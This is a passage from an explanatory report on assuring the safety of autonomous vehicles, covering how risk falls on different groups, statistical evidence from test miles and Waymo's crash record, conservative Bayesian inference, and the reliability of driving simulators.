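One reply is that the total number of injuries is what matters, and it falls by 30 a year. Shariff and colleagues cite a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which estimated that introducing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for near-perfect ones. This is a serious argument against demanding perfection, but a weaker one for making pedestrians worse off, because a developer can often reduce the shift of risk onto them by changing a threshold or a speed limit, without delaying the technology for years.

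Another reply draws on crash data. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's own peer-reviewed research, which covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than human drivers would have had. If these figures are right, the feared shift has not happened in that fleet. However, the figures come from one American operator, and the total for pedestrians could hide a rise in risk for a smaller group, such as children getting off school buses.

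The third possibility is to set a condition for each group. HSE's guidance for chemical sites required that no group or individual face relatively high risks that are not ALARP, and it let assessors demand more spending where children or elderly people were nearby. The Department for Transport states that safer roads overall should not come at the expense of any group of road users. But its draft principle only requires vehicles to avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group, which would permit some increase. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne report their law firm's objection that another principle, under which vehicles should be "considerate around" vulnerable people, is weaker than the careful and competent standard it is supposed to support.

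Setting a condition on the risk to each group seems the best of these answers, but it is hard to verify that a fleet meets it. The smaller the group, the longer the fleet has to drive before its crash record shows whether that group is worse off.

### Who is involved when nobody is driving?

Safety rules often allow more risk for people who work with a hazard than for bystanders. According to Hansard (2002), the record of the UK Parliament, the radiation limit since 2000 has been 20 millisieverts a year for an adult employee and 1 for a member of the public. The usual justification is that employees know about the hazard, have training and equipment, and accept the risk as part of a paid job. For the carrier, knowledge and training are firmer grounds for a separate limit than consent, since a soldier can't easily refuse an order to work beside it.

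The driver and loading crew of an ordinary truck are clearly involved with it. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that, because the carrier has no driver, the boundary between people who are involved and people who are not may be unclear. The technician who repairs the carrier is involved. A soldier from another unit who takes a short cut through the yard has no training for the carrier, and neither does the civilian cook who crosses the yard every morning.

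Whether a person is classed as involved can decide whether a system passes. Suppose the army tolerates a yearly risk of death of one in 1,000 for involved people and one in 20,000 for everyone else. The cook crosses the yard as often as the soldiers and shares their risk of one in 10,000. The carrier passes by a wide margin if the team classes her as involved, and fails otherwise. A project under pressure will be tempted to class her as involved, even though this does nothing to reduce her risk. The team should have to state what makes someone involved, such as completing a training course and having a way to stop the vehicle, and treat everyone else as the public.

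Adelard proposes agreeing clear boundaries with qualified staff and duty holders, and limiting contact where possible. Both can work on a closed site. A gate can admit only people on a list that shows who has had training. The team can also mark separate paths and allow loading only when the motor is off. If this reduces encounters from 50 to five a year per carrier, each person's risk falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the carrier meets both limits. Limiting contact works even if the team has badly misjudged how often the software misses people.

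Passengers choose to get into a driverless taxi, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers have not agreed to the risk. Because anyone can use a public street, a team should assume that everyone outside the vehicle is uninvolved. Public authorities consent on their behalf. Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* reports that Transport for London can approve or refuse fully driverless services but can't directly manage or license them. London's mayor wants more control, including the option of limiting the number of vehicles. Such approval gives residents a say through their elected representatives, but no individual resident can refuse.

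Operators can still limit contact by choosing roads, speeds and hours, and they can keep a trained person in the car. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that London's first service runs under private hire licences, which require a human driver, and that a permit route for driverless services had been available since May but no one had used it. With a driver in the seat, an involved person can again stop the vehicle. That helps people outside only if the driver keeps paying attention, which the operator in Tempe did not.

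### Can experts settle what is tolerable?

For tolerability, Adelard suggests a review by qualified staff, considering the wider implications, and limiting use. Experts are well placed to find a wrong unit, an image score used as a failure rate, or a group that the analysis left out. They can also state the criterion, for example that the army will accept one expected death in 200 years of fleet operation in return for fewer soldiers driving supply trucks under fire. But expertise in braking or neural networks cannot show that this exchange is right, so the people who bear the risk, or those who answer to them, have to accept or reject it.

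In Britain, Parliament will vote on the Statement, which is a more legitimate way to set the standard for public roads than a review by engineers. Developers will still have to interpret "careful and competent" for each vehicle. The carrier's duty holder can approve a risk limit for soldiers under military authority, but has a much weaker claim to decide for the villagers on its supply route. "Consider the wider implications" is too vague to guide either decision. A team could make it usable by recording, for each exposed group, the risk before and after deployment, how the group benefits and who represented it.

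Limiting use is again the most dependable mitigation, though it protects the population better than it protects each person. If the army cuts its fleet from 20 carriers to two, the expected number of collisions falls by 90%. But if the remaining two work only in the yard that the cook crosses every morning, her risk may not fall at all.

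## Can a probability be given to machine learning failures?

The carrier's risk score depended on the assumption that its camera software misses one crouching soldier in 100. Bloomfield and colleagues list the difficulty of finding such numbers as a defeater for CH1.5, the claim about credible causes. They suggest using staff qualified in machine learning, assuming the worst case if necessary, and gaining experience through limited initial deployment.

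The team needs some number because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, a developer limits the risk from a harm of fixed severity by bounding its frequency. Much recent work has made AI systems more reliable, but it doesn't provide a bound because neither the starting reliability nor the size of the improvement is known.

### From image scores to collisions

Suppose the camera software misses 5% of the people in a set of test images. To turn this into a collision rate, the team needs to know which misses are dangerous, how often people are in the carrier's way, and how long a miss lasts.

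Many of the missed people will be small, distant figures that the carrier could not hit. Suppose the software misses only 1% of people near enough to be hit. As before, a soldier crouches in the carrier's path 50 times a year, the camera takes 30 images of him before the carrier has to brake, and a missed soldier fails to get clear one time in 20.

The remaining unknown is q, the probability that the software misses him in an image after missing him in the previous one. The probability that it misses him in all 30 images is 0.01 × q²⁹.

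| q | Probability of missing him in all 30 images | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 10⁻⁶⁰ | Effectively none |
| 80% | 0.0015% | One in 26,000 years |
| 90% | 0.047% | One in 850 years |
| 99% | 0.75% | One in 54 years |

The image score is the same in every row, but on the earlier risk matrix the carrier's risk is tolerable if ALARP when q is 80% and intolerable when q is 99%. A benchmark that scores each image separately doesn't measure q. In reality, q probably rises during an encounter, because a soldier whom the software has already missed 20 times is likely to be of a kind it can't recognise.

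The team can avoid the problem by scoring whole encounters instead of images. It will then need far more recordings, since 30 images of one soldier count as one trial.

### How many hours without a failure?

The team could also run the carrier and count its dangerous failures. If these occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the carrier therefore needs about

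n = 3/r

hours without a failure. For a rate of one in 1,000 hours, that is 3,000 hours. For one failure in a billion demands, the standard for the most critical computer systems, it is three billion demands.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95% confidence" here means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of such a clean record would be at most 5%. This is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound.

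The numbers are much larger for road deaths. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter) gives the American rate as 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025 and 1.02 in the first half of 2026. To show that its rate is lower, a fleet would need to drive 272 million miles without a death for the 2025 figure, or 294 million for the 2026 figure. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) made the same calculation with a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. The requirement has hardly changed since then, but fleets have grown. Waymo now drives more than four million miles a week, so it covers that distance in about 16 months.

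### When something fails or the software changes

A single failure raises the requirement from 3/r to about 4.7/r, and two raise it to 6.3/r. At the 2025 fatality rate, these requirements are 431 million and 572 million miles.

The team also has to decide what counts as a failure. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a crash in Dallas in which a car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. A count of every fatal crash involving a Waymo would include this one, even if the Waymo did nothing wrong. To leave out such crashes, someone has to judge who was at fault, and a company has an interest in judging in its own favour.

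A fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers will have some fatal crashes, and it needs far more miles to show its advantage. If its true fatal crash rate is 20% below the human one, a rough calculation suggests it would have to drive about five billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating any improvement.

Software updates are a harder problem because, strictly, the count of miles restarts with each new version. The earlier miles are evidence about the old version. If a version stays in use for six weeks and covers 24 million miles without a death, that supports an upper bound of 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about 11 times the human rate.

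Waymo pools the miles of all its releases, arguing that dividing them would weaken the statistics and that researchers pool different manufacturers' products when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging the fleet's record so far, but less reliable for predicting how the next version will behave, because an update can introduce a failure that no earlier version had, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses.

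### Adding a cautious prior belief

Before a system goes into operation, the team usually has test results and knows how it designed the system. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with operating experience. But it normally requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one in that much detail.

Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others, requires only a partial prior belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that belief. The method calculates the lowest confidence that any of them gives after being updated with the operating results.

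For example, the carrier's team is 80% confident, before any trial, that the carrier has less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. It wants to be 95% confident of less than one in 1,000. The least favourable distribution places the whole 80% at one in 100,000, the worst rate the belief allows. It places the other 20% just above one in 1,000, where an unacceptable carrier is most likely to get through the trial undetected. After n hours without a failure, the team's confidence is

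0.8e^(−0.00001n) / (0.8e^(−0.00001n) + 0.2e^(−0.001n)).

This reaches 95% after about 1,570 hours, roughly half the 3,000 that the simple rule requires. It also supports the stronger claim that, given the prior belief, the probability of an acceptable rate is at least 95%.

The saving depends heavily on the prior belief. A team that starts with 90% confidence needs 750 hours, while one that starts with 50% needs 2,970 and saves almost nothing.

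The team must also have prior confidence in a lower failure rate than the one it wants to show. If it is 80% confident only of the target rate itself, say less than one failure in 1,000 hours, the least favourable distribution puts 80% of the probability just below that rate and 20% just above it. No trial can distinguish the two, so the team's confidence stays at 80% however long the carrier runs.

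A failure during the trial causes another difficulty, because the belief allows the least favourable distribution to place the 80% at a failure rate of zero, which a single failure would rule out. The team therefore has to add a floor, a failure rate that it is sure the carrier can't go below. This is easy to justify for machine learning. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that nobody can expect a vehicle's driving software to be free of faults. In that paper's analysis, confidence can still grow towards certainty after failures, but more failures require more testing, and consecutive failures require more still.

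### Enlarging a deployment in steps

The same reasoning can guide a deployment that starts small. At each stage, the duty holder needs to know the probability that a dangerous failure will occur before the next review, which is easier to bound than the long-run failure rate.

With the same 80% belief and the worst case assumed for the remaining 20%, the probability of a dangerous failure after 100 failure-free hours is at most 0.8% in the next ten hours, about 6% in the next 100 and about 15% in the next 900. If the team doubles its total experience at each stage, this upper limit stays near 6% for the first few stages. Running the 900 hours as a single stage multiplies total experience by ten and more than doubles the limit.

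The calculation still allows about a 20% probability of a dangerous failure in the first hours, because the team has a 20% doubt and in the worst case the carrier fails almost at once. In this first stage, the team has to protect people by means that don't depend on the estimate, such as putting up a fence and limiting the carrier to walking pace.

All of these figures assume stable conditions. A duty holder can reasonably extend the clean record from the yard to ten more carriers running the same software there, but not to carriers in the village, because the record includes no encounters with market stalls or children. A duty holder who enlarges a deployment should therefore change the number of vehicles, the place or the software one at a time, and give little weight to earlier operating hours after a change of place.

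### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo is the best test of learning by deployment, because it started with few cars and has published its mileage. Its Safety Impact page covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The page compares Waymo's crashes on surface streets, regardless of fault, with those of average human drivers in the same areas.

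The counts in the table are rounded from Waymo's figures. The last column gives a 95% Poisson interval calculated from those counts. The interval treats the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Average human drivers over the same distance | Interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 79–85% |
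| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 77–85% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 84–97% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 74–94% |
| Injury, with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 63–92% |

The reduction varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear injury crashes fell by 48%. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against a benchmark of 13, but this difference is not statistically significant.

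Waymo's staff developed the methods behind these figures and published them in peer-reviewed journals, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than among drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. But the reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo.

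The most useful outside analysis is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even trivial contacts to the US regulator, while human drivers often fail to report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the accounts of 736 incidents involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

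On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with a nonfatal injury, the ratio was 0.19, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.32. For crashes with cyclists it was 1.19, but that figure came from three crashes and its interval was 0.38 to 3.69, so it is almost no evidence of whether Waymo's rate was higher or lower than the human rate. In San Francisco, Waymo's overall rate was only 35% below the human rate.

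Both analyses find an improvement over average drivers, but they use very different benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo calculates that average drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are defensible, and the lower figure covers a wider urban area. But the fivefold difference makes the size of the improvement much less certain than Waymo's percentages suggest. Waymo's result for serious injuries would hold even if its benchmark were five times too high. Average drivers would then have had about 12 serious-injury crashes, and the probability of three or fewer by chance would be about 0.3%.

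Teoh and colleagues describe other limits. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they studied were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Their judgements about police reports were subjective. Although the researchers were independent, Waymo supplied the mileage figures. They could not calculate rates for other companies because none had published enough mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. This can show whether intersection crashes have become a smaller share of all crashes, but not whether the total number of crashes has fallen.

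Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars drove into construction zones, and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. It includes illegal passes of school buses only if they end in a crash.

### The missing evidence on deaths

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report deaths as a separate category. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. At the human rate they would have expected about 1.1, so average human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes over the same distance.

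Short records can look more impressive than they are. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, with about a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo's explanation for the missing category has become less convincing as its mileage has grown. The human benchmark in the IIHS study is about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles, twice the national death rate, partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would include about six fatal involvements. A count of zero or one would be informative, because an average driver would match that record less than 2% of the time, but four or five would be inconclusive. Six is a rough figure because the mix of cities and years differs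 from the IIHS study, but Waymo could still publish its count and let others judge it.

The evidence is now strong that Waymo's fleet has fewer injury and airbag crashes on surface streets than average human drivers in the same places. It is also strong for serious injuries, although that result still relies on Waymo's own analysis. For deaths, freeway driving, any single software version, and other companies, the published evidence is weak or missing.

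### How well do the three mitigations work?

Machine learning specialists can greatly improve the first calculation because they are the most likely to know that the software loses crouching figures for seconds at a time, or that the test images came from one sunny week. They can't determine a network's failure rate by inspecting it. If a team wants a prior belief from them, a stated confidence of 80% should mean that they are right about four times in five, and few specialists have a long enough record on comparable systems to show this. A team should therefore work out how much the answer changes with the prior. For the carrier, lowering the prior from 80% to 50% nearly doubles the trial needed.

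Assuming that the learned component always fails avoids the need to estimate its failure probability, but this is often too severe. If the carrier's software misses every crouching soldier, there are 50 × 1/20 = 2.5 collisions a year. The proximity sensor, which fails one time in 100, reduces this to one collision in 40 years, which is still intolerable on the risk matrix. The same sensor made the risk tolerable when the team assumed the software would detect 99 soldiers in 100. Even a good design will fail the assessment under the worst-case assumption if its safety depends on the learned component.

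It is still useful in design, because the team can use it to work out how much the other controls would have to achieve on their own. A second independent sensor of the same quality would bring the carrier's risk back into the tolerable range without any credit for the software. Where no such control exists, conservative Bayesian inference is a better pessimistic approach, because it assumes only the worst case consistent with what the team has reason to believe.

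Limited deployment produces the most trustworthy numbers of the three, but it exposes people to the system. Under the 3/r rule, a carrier whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit would be expected to have three dangerous failures during a trial long enough to test that limit.

A 272-million-mile robotaxi trial adds no deaths if the taxis replace human driving and are no worse than average human drivers, who would also kill about three people over that distance. But the trial can change who bears the risk. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes how a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour in Santa Monica braked but struck a student who had crossed quickly between two queuing vehicles. She had minor injuries, and a human driver might have hit her too.

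Bloomfield and Rushby accept some "learning by doing" with new technologies where society can tolerate some failures, but not for systems whose failure would be irreversible or have serious consequences for society. A carrier that moves at walking pace inside a fenced area is clearly a case where it is acceptable.

A team can also gather evidence about the miss rate before it exposes anyone, by testing with dummies. The 3/r rule works for encounters as well as hours, so 3,000 approaches to crouching dummies without a complete miss would show, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below one in 1,000. The result applies only to soldiers who look like the dummies, in the conditions of the test. Simulated encounters cost even less, but they are valid evidence only if the simulator reproduces the scenes that make the real software fail.

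## When can a simulator be trusted?

A poor simulator affects more than the estimate of how often the carrier's software misses a soldier. Adelard lists unreliable simulation tools as a defeater for "multiple claims", because a team runs simulations to discover hazards (CH1.4), find their causes (CH1.5) and test whether a control works (CH1.6). Bloomfield and colleagues name simulation results as evidence for all three claims. The team may also use simulated failure rates to argue that the risk is tolerable. One error in the simulator can therefore hide a hazard, make a useless control look effective and lower the risk score.

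### Poor fidelity and faulty implementation

A simulator can misrepresent sensors, physics and human behaviour. For example, the simulated camera may never have mud on its lens, the wheels may grip wet grass as well as they grip gravel, and the soldiers may never step backwards without looking. Bloomfield and colleagues cite blocky, low-resolution objects, moving trees and unrealistically fast pedestrians. A network that rejects such scenes may be working correctly, and training it on them may reinforce the wrong behaviour.

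Fidelity is probably harder to achieve for the carrier than for a taxi. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) points out that the established tools for describing scenarios mostly suit road networks with clear traffic rules. They are less suited to open terrain, where wind, poor satellite reception and animals can affect a vehicle.

A simulator with a faulty implementation doesn't do what its designers intended. A bug might place the range finder half a metre too high, or a message from the simulated camera might arrive late. The same test might also pass on one run and fail on the next. Repeating tests can reveal this inconsistency, but it can't establish fidelity, because a correctly implemented simulator with the wrong physics gives the same wrong answer every time.

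### From the computer to the road

Bloomfield and colleagues compare four test set-ups. In a fully virtual test, the simulated surroundings and the learned software both run on ordinary computers. The team can start early, stage collisions without hurting anyone and record every variable, which makes faults easier to trace. But the software may behave differently in the vehicle, and the simulator may leave out effects such as jolts from rough ground or water in the electronics.

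With hardware in the loop, the carrier's own computer processes the simulated input. This can reveal that the camera software takes 300 milliseconds per image on that computer instead of the 50 it took in the office. At 5 metres per second, the carrier travels 1.25 metres further during the extra 250 milliseconds. The input may still be artificial, for example if the real camera is pointed at a room full of monitors. Volunteers can take part, but they may behave differently when nothing can hit them.

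On a test track, the light, mud and vibration are real, and unplanned events can occur with little risk to outsiders. The team has less control over conditions than in a simulator, so it can't easily repeat a test or work out why the carrier failed. Trials in the village add real people and market stalls, but the carrier could hit them.

Tests generally become more realistic but less controlled as they move from computer simulation to the village. However, a track with only dummies on it may represent human behaviour less well than a simulation based on recordings of real villagers.

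### The same tests in two simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested PeVi, a pedestrian warning system that alerts the driver but doesn't brake, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Each scenario had one car on a straight street and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find collisions and near misses. It generated 400 scenarios in each simulator. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of them in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC.

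Results for individual scenarios often differed between the two simulators. When Borg and colleagues reran the 229 PreScan failures in Pro-SiVIC, only 78 failed again. In 106 of the others, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, and in the remaining 45 they did, but PeVi detected the pedestrian. Another 38 scenarios were safe in PreScan but unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. When scenarios from Pro-SiVIC were rerun in PreScan, 212 of the 236 failures recurred and no safe scenario became unsafe. The results therefore matched for 94% of the scenarios from Pro-SiVIC but only 53% of those from PreScan.

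The method causes some of this disagreement. A search algorithm selects the worst scenarios in its own simulator, including any that depend on that simulator's quirks. A small shift can also turn a near miss into a safe pass. But some shifts were large. In 62 of the 400 PreScan scenarios, the closest distance between car and pedestrian differed by at least 4 metres.

The failures also seemed to have different causes in the two simulators. In PreScan most occurred at high car speeds, while in Pro-SiVIC most occurred when the pedestrian moved in certain directions and at certain speeds. The only consistent finding was that PeVi fails when the car travels at 72 kilometres per hour or more. Borg and colleagues did not test a real car, so it is unknown which simulator was more accurate.

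In one comparison, the closest distances were fairly consistent, but the time to collision, which came from the simulated sensor, often differed greatly. One recommendation is to use measures that depend as little as possible on a simulator's internals. This advice is good for testing brakes or route planning, but less helpful to the carrier's team, whose main worry is what the camera fails to detect.

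### The same test twice

Engineers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others when nothing has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured flakiness in five combinations of simulator and driving software, using the open-source simulators CARLA and BeamNG. They ran randomly generated tests several times each and found that between 1% and 74% were flaky, depending on the combination and the safety requirement. The set-up that checked only whether the car stayed in its lane had the lowest rate.

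In one test by Amini and colleagues, the car avoided a cyclist on one run and hit him on the next. In another, it drove normally on one run but on a later run left the road, crossed a car park and crashed into a building. They also compared running each random test once with running it several times and keeping the worst result. Repeating the tests exposed between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the set-up.

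*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, shows that the problem persists with a more recent driving system. Of the 220 short benchmark routes it drove in CARLA, 43.6% were flaky. Runs diverged considerably within ten seconds, and the requirement not to hit other vehicles was among the most affected. In another simulator, MetaDrive, only three tests in 1,000 were flaky, but the scenarios contained no pedestrians or cyclists and a much simpler system did the driving, so the lower rate doesn't make MetaDrive the better choice for a hazard analysis.

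One likely cause of variation between identical runs is the game engine on which many simulators rely. Game engines perform calculations in parallel to draw images quickly, and the order in which the calculations finish can vary. A tiny resulting difference in an image changes the braking slightly, which changes the next image, and so on. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between identical runs in CARLA. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) still describes such variation as a problem in several common simulators.

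Variation can also be deliberate. A simulated lidar may drop weak points at random, as a real one does. Osikowicz and colleagues accept this if engineers control the randomness with a recorded seed, so they can reproduce any run exactly.

Uncontrolled variation makes it hard to tell whether a control works. Suppose the carrier hits a soldier in half the runs of a scenario. The team adds a control, runs the scenario once and sees no collision. A useless control would pass that test half the time, but would pass five runs in a row only about 3% of the time. If the carrier hits the soldier in one run out of 20, the team needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

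*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of test cases were flaky and that the researchers discarded them. Discarding flaky tests is understandable when building a dataset but dangerous in a hazard analysis, because a small difference in such a test may determine whether the carrier hits someone. The team should examine these tests closely.

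### A model car and its digital twin

Comparisons with a physical vehicle are more informative. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale electric car on a closed track with its digital twin, a simulated copy with the same camera settings. They tested three existing neural networks that steer a car along a lane. The physical car couldn't measure its position in the lane, so they trained another network to estimate it from the car's camera images.

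The two cars took statistically different paths, even though the networks' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between them. This can happen because each command changes the car's position and therefore its next camera image. A car whose heading is off by one degree ends up 35 centimetres to one side after 20 metres unless it corrects itself. A team that compares only the network's outputs for single images would miss the difference in paths.

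Stocco and colleagues then ran 642 simulations with degraded images and with images deliberately altered to mislead the networks. Degraded images caused more failures, and more severe ones, in the physical car than in the simulated one, while deliberate attacks caused fewer. The simulator therefore underestimated the danger from degraded images and overestimated the danger from attacks, so no single correction factor would have fixed its results.

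Although the simulator's predictions were imperfect, checking how uncertain each network was in simulation made it possible to halve the number of physical tests. The experiment used a toy-sized car at low speed with no traffic, so the reduction may not carry over to a full-sized vehicle.

### Credibility for a stated purpose

A team can validate a simulator only for a particular use. Say the carrier's team wants to simulate stopping on dry gravel from up to 5 metres per second. It makes 20 real stops and simulates the same 20. On average the simulated carrier stops 0.3 metres shorter than the real one, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. To allow for both, the team counts a simulated approach as a pass only if the carrier stops at least

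0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.1 metres

from the soldier. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a real carrier with exactly that simulated margin would still hit him about 2% of the time, so the team may want a larger one. The margin also applies only to dry gravel, and the team needs new stops for wet grass.

The simulated camera has to be validated separately. The team can photograph soldiers in the yard, recreate the same scenes in the simulator and run the network on both sets of images. The team should then check whether the network misses the same soldiers in both. If it misses 5% in each set but they are different soldiers, the simulator reproduces the error rate but doesn't show which soldiers the network would miss in real images.

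EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, similarly lets manufacturers use virtual tests if they can show that their tools are credible. Manufacturers must address what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, how sound the data and algorithms are, what skills the users need, and whether the tools suit the vehicle and its operational design domain. Non-binding United Nations guidelines take the same approach and combine virtual tests with track tests, road tests, audits and in-service monitoring.

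Tool qualification addresses faults in the simulator's implementation. The team asks how such a fault could affect the safety case and whether anyone would notice. The team can place an object 10 metres away and check that the simulated range finder reports 10 metres. It can also switch off the simulated camera and all the guards, and check that the carrier hits the soldier. If the carrier doesn't hit the soldier, earlier tests may have passed only because the simulator can't register a collision.

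### Testing Adelard's mitigations

Adelard first suggests reviewing the simulator's outputs for validity. A reviewer would easily notice the car that crashed into a building. But both runs of the encounter with the cyclist looked realistic, and a reviewer who watched only the successful one would not have suspected a problem. Reviewers therefore need to see several runs of the same test. They should also check tests that passed, since a pass may mean only that the simulated soldier never reached the carrier's path.

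Benchmarking a simulator requires something to compare it with, and the cheapest option is a second simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) describes tests of lane-keeping software in two general-purpose simulators. The combined results predicted failures on a digital twin better than either simulator's results alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) explains that tests should be more reliable when two simulators agree on them.

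How to combine the two simulators' results depends on what they are used for. An engineer with limited time can sensibly start with failures that occur in both. But if Borg and colleagues had kept only those, they would have discarded 151 of the 229 PreScan failures. In a hazard analysis, a failure in either simulator should stay open until someone explains it, and a control should have to work in both.

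Agreement between simulators, like agreement between sensors, is weaker evidence if they share a gap. The digital twin in the 2023 experiment was itself a simulation. Real data provide a better benchmark. For example, Volvo simulated a set of conditions after the Tempe crash, and Thatcham Research then repeated them on a track.

The other suggestions are to improve the tools or review how they are likely to fail. According to *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, some vendors of commercial simulators claim that their products are fully deterministic, which would remove flakiness without improving fidelity. Reviewing likely failures takes little effort and can be very effective. Borg and colleagues checked the connection between Pro-SiVIC and PeVi, and found that PeVi missed one message in five because the software that ran it was too slow.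 They ran each scenario 20 times, used the most frequent result and concluded that the losses had not affected it. A team that hadn't measured the losses might have blamed PeVi for failures caused by the connection.

### Common events and rare ones

All of these mitigations work best for events that the team can observe often. Suppose the team validates its simulator against 1,000 recorded encounters, 990 with the soldier standing or walking and ten with the soldier crouching. If the simulator predicts the 990 correctly and the ten incorrectly, its overall accuracy is 99%, although it is useless for the hazard that worries the team most. Reporting accuracy separately for each type of encounter reveals the failure, but ten encounters provide little evidence. Even if the simulator had predicted all ten correctly, the team could conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate for crouching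 soldiers was below 26%.

Running more simulations doesn't make up for gaps in the simulator. A million simulated encounters without a collision would put the simulated collision rate below three in a million. But if 1% of real encounters involve something the simulator leaves out, and the carrier fails in a tenth of those, the real rate is at least one in 1,000, however many encounters the team simulates.

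Some developers now use learned world models, which are neural networks trained on recorded driving to generate the next camera images in response to the vehicle's actions. These images can look much more realistic than a game engine's. However, the recordings contain few rare events, so the network may depict them convincingly but wrongly. Reviewers would find such errors harder to notice than blocky pedestrians, and they have no equations of motion to inspect. A team that uses a world model therefore needs at least as much real validation data as it would with an ordinary simulator.

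In their template for a learned sensor, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the problem, including a hierarchy of simulations of different fidelity. The carrier's team could run 100,000 scenarios in a simple simulator that treats people as moving cylinders, rerun the worst 1,000 with detailed camera images, and repeat 50 of those on a track with dummies. It should also rerun a random sample of the scenarios that the carrier passed, because the simple simulator may have passed some wrongly. If all 200 scenarios in such a sample pass in the detailed simulator, the 3/r rule puts the rate of wrong passes below 1.5%, as judged by that simulator.

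They also suggest tail sampling, which means testing difficult cases more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. If crouching soldiers make up 1% of encounters and half of the simulated ones, the team multiplies each collision with a crouching soldier by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. So 100 such collisions in 10,000 runs, with no others, correspond to a rate of

100 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.0002,

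or one in 5,000 encounters. This saves a great deal of computing, but the 1% has to come from observation. If the true share in the village is 5%, the rate is five times higher.

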